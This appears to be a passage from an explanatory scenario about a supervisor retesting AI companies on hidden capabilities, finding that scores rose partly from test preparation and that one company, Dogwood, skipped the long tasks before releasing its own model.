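Six months later, the supervisor runs the test again with new hidden abilities. Suppose all five companies now find 17 or more. Some of that improvement will come from preparing for the test, since the companies knew about the long tasks and may have assigned their best people. So the examiners also look at how each company tested its next real model. They find that Dogwood ran the long tasks for the supervisor's test but skipped them before releasing its own model, and the supervisor sends it another letter.
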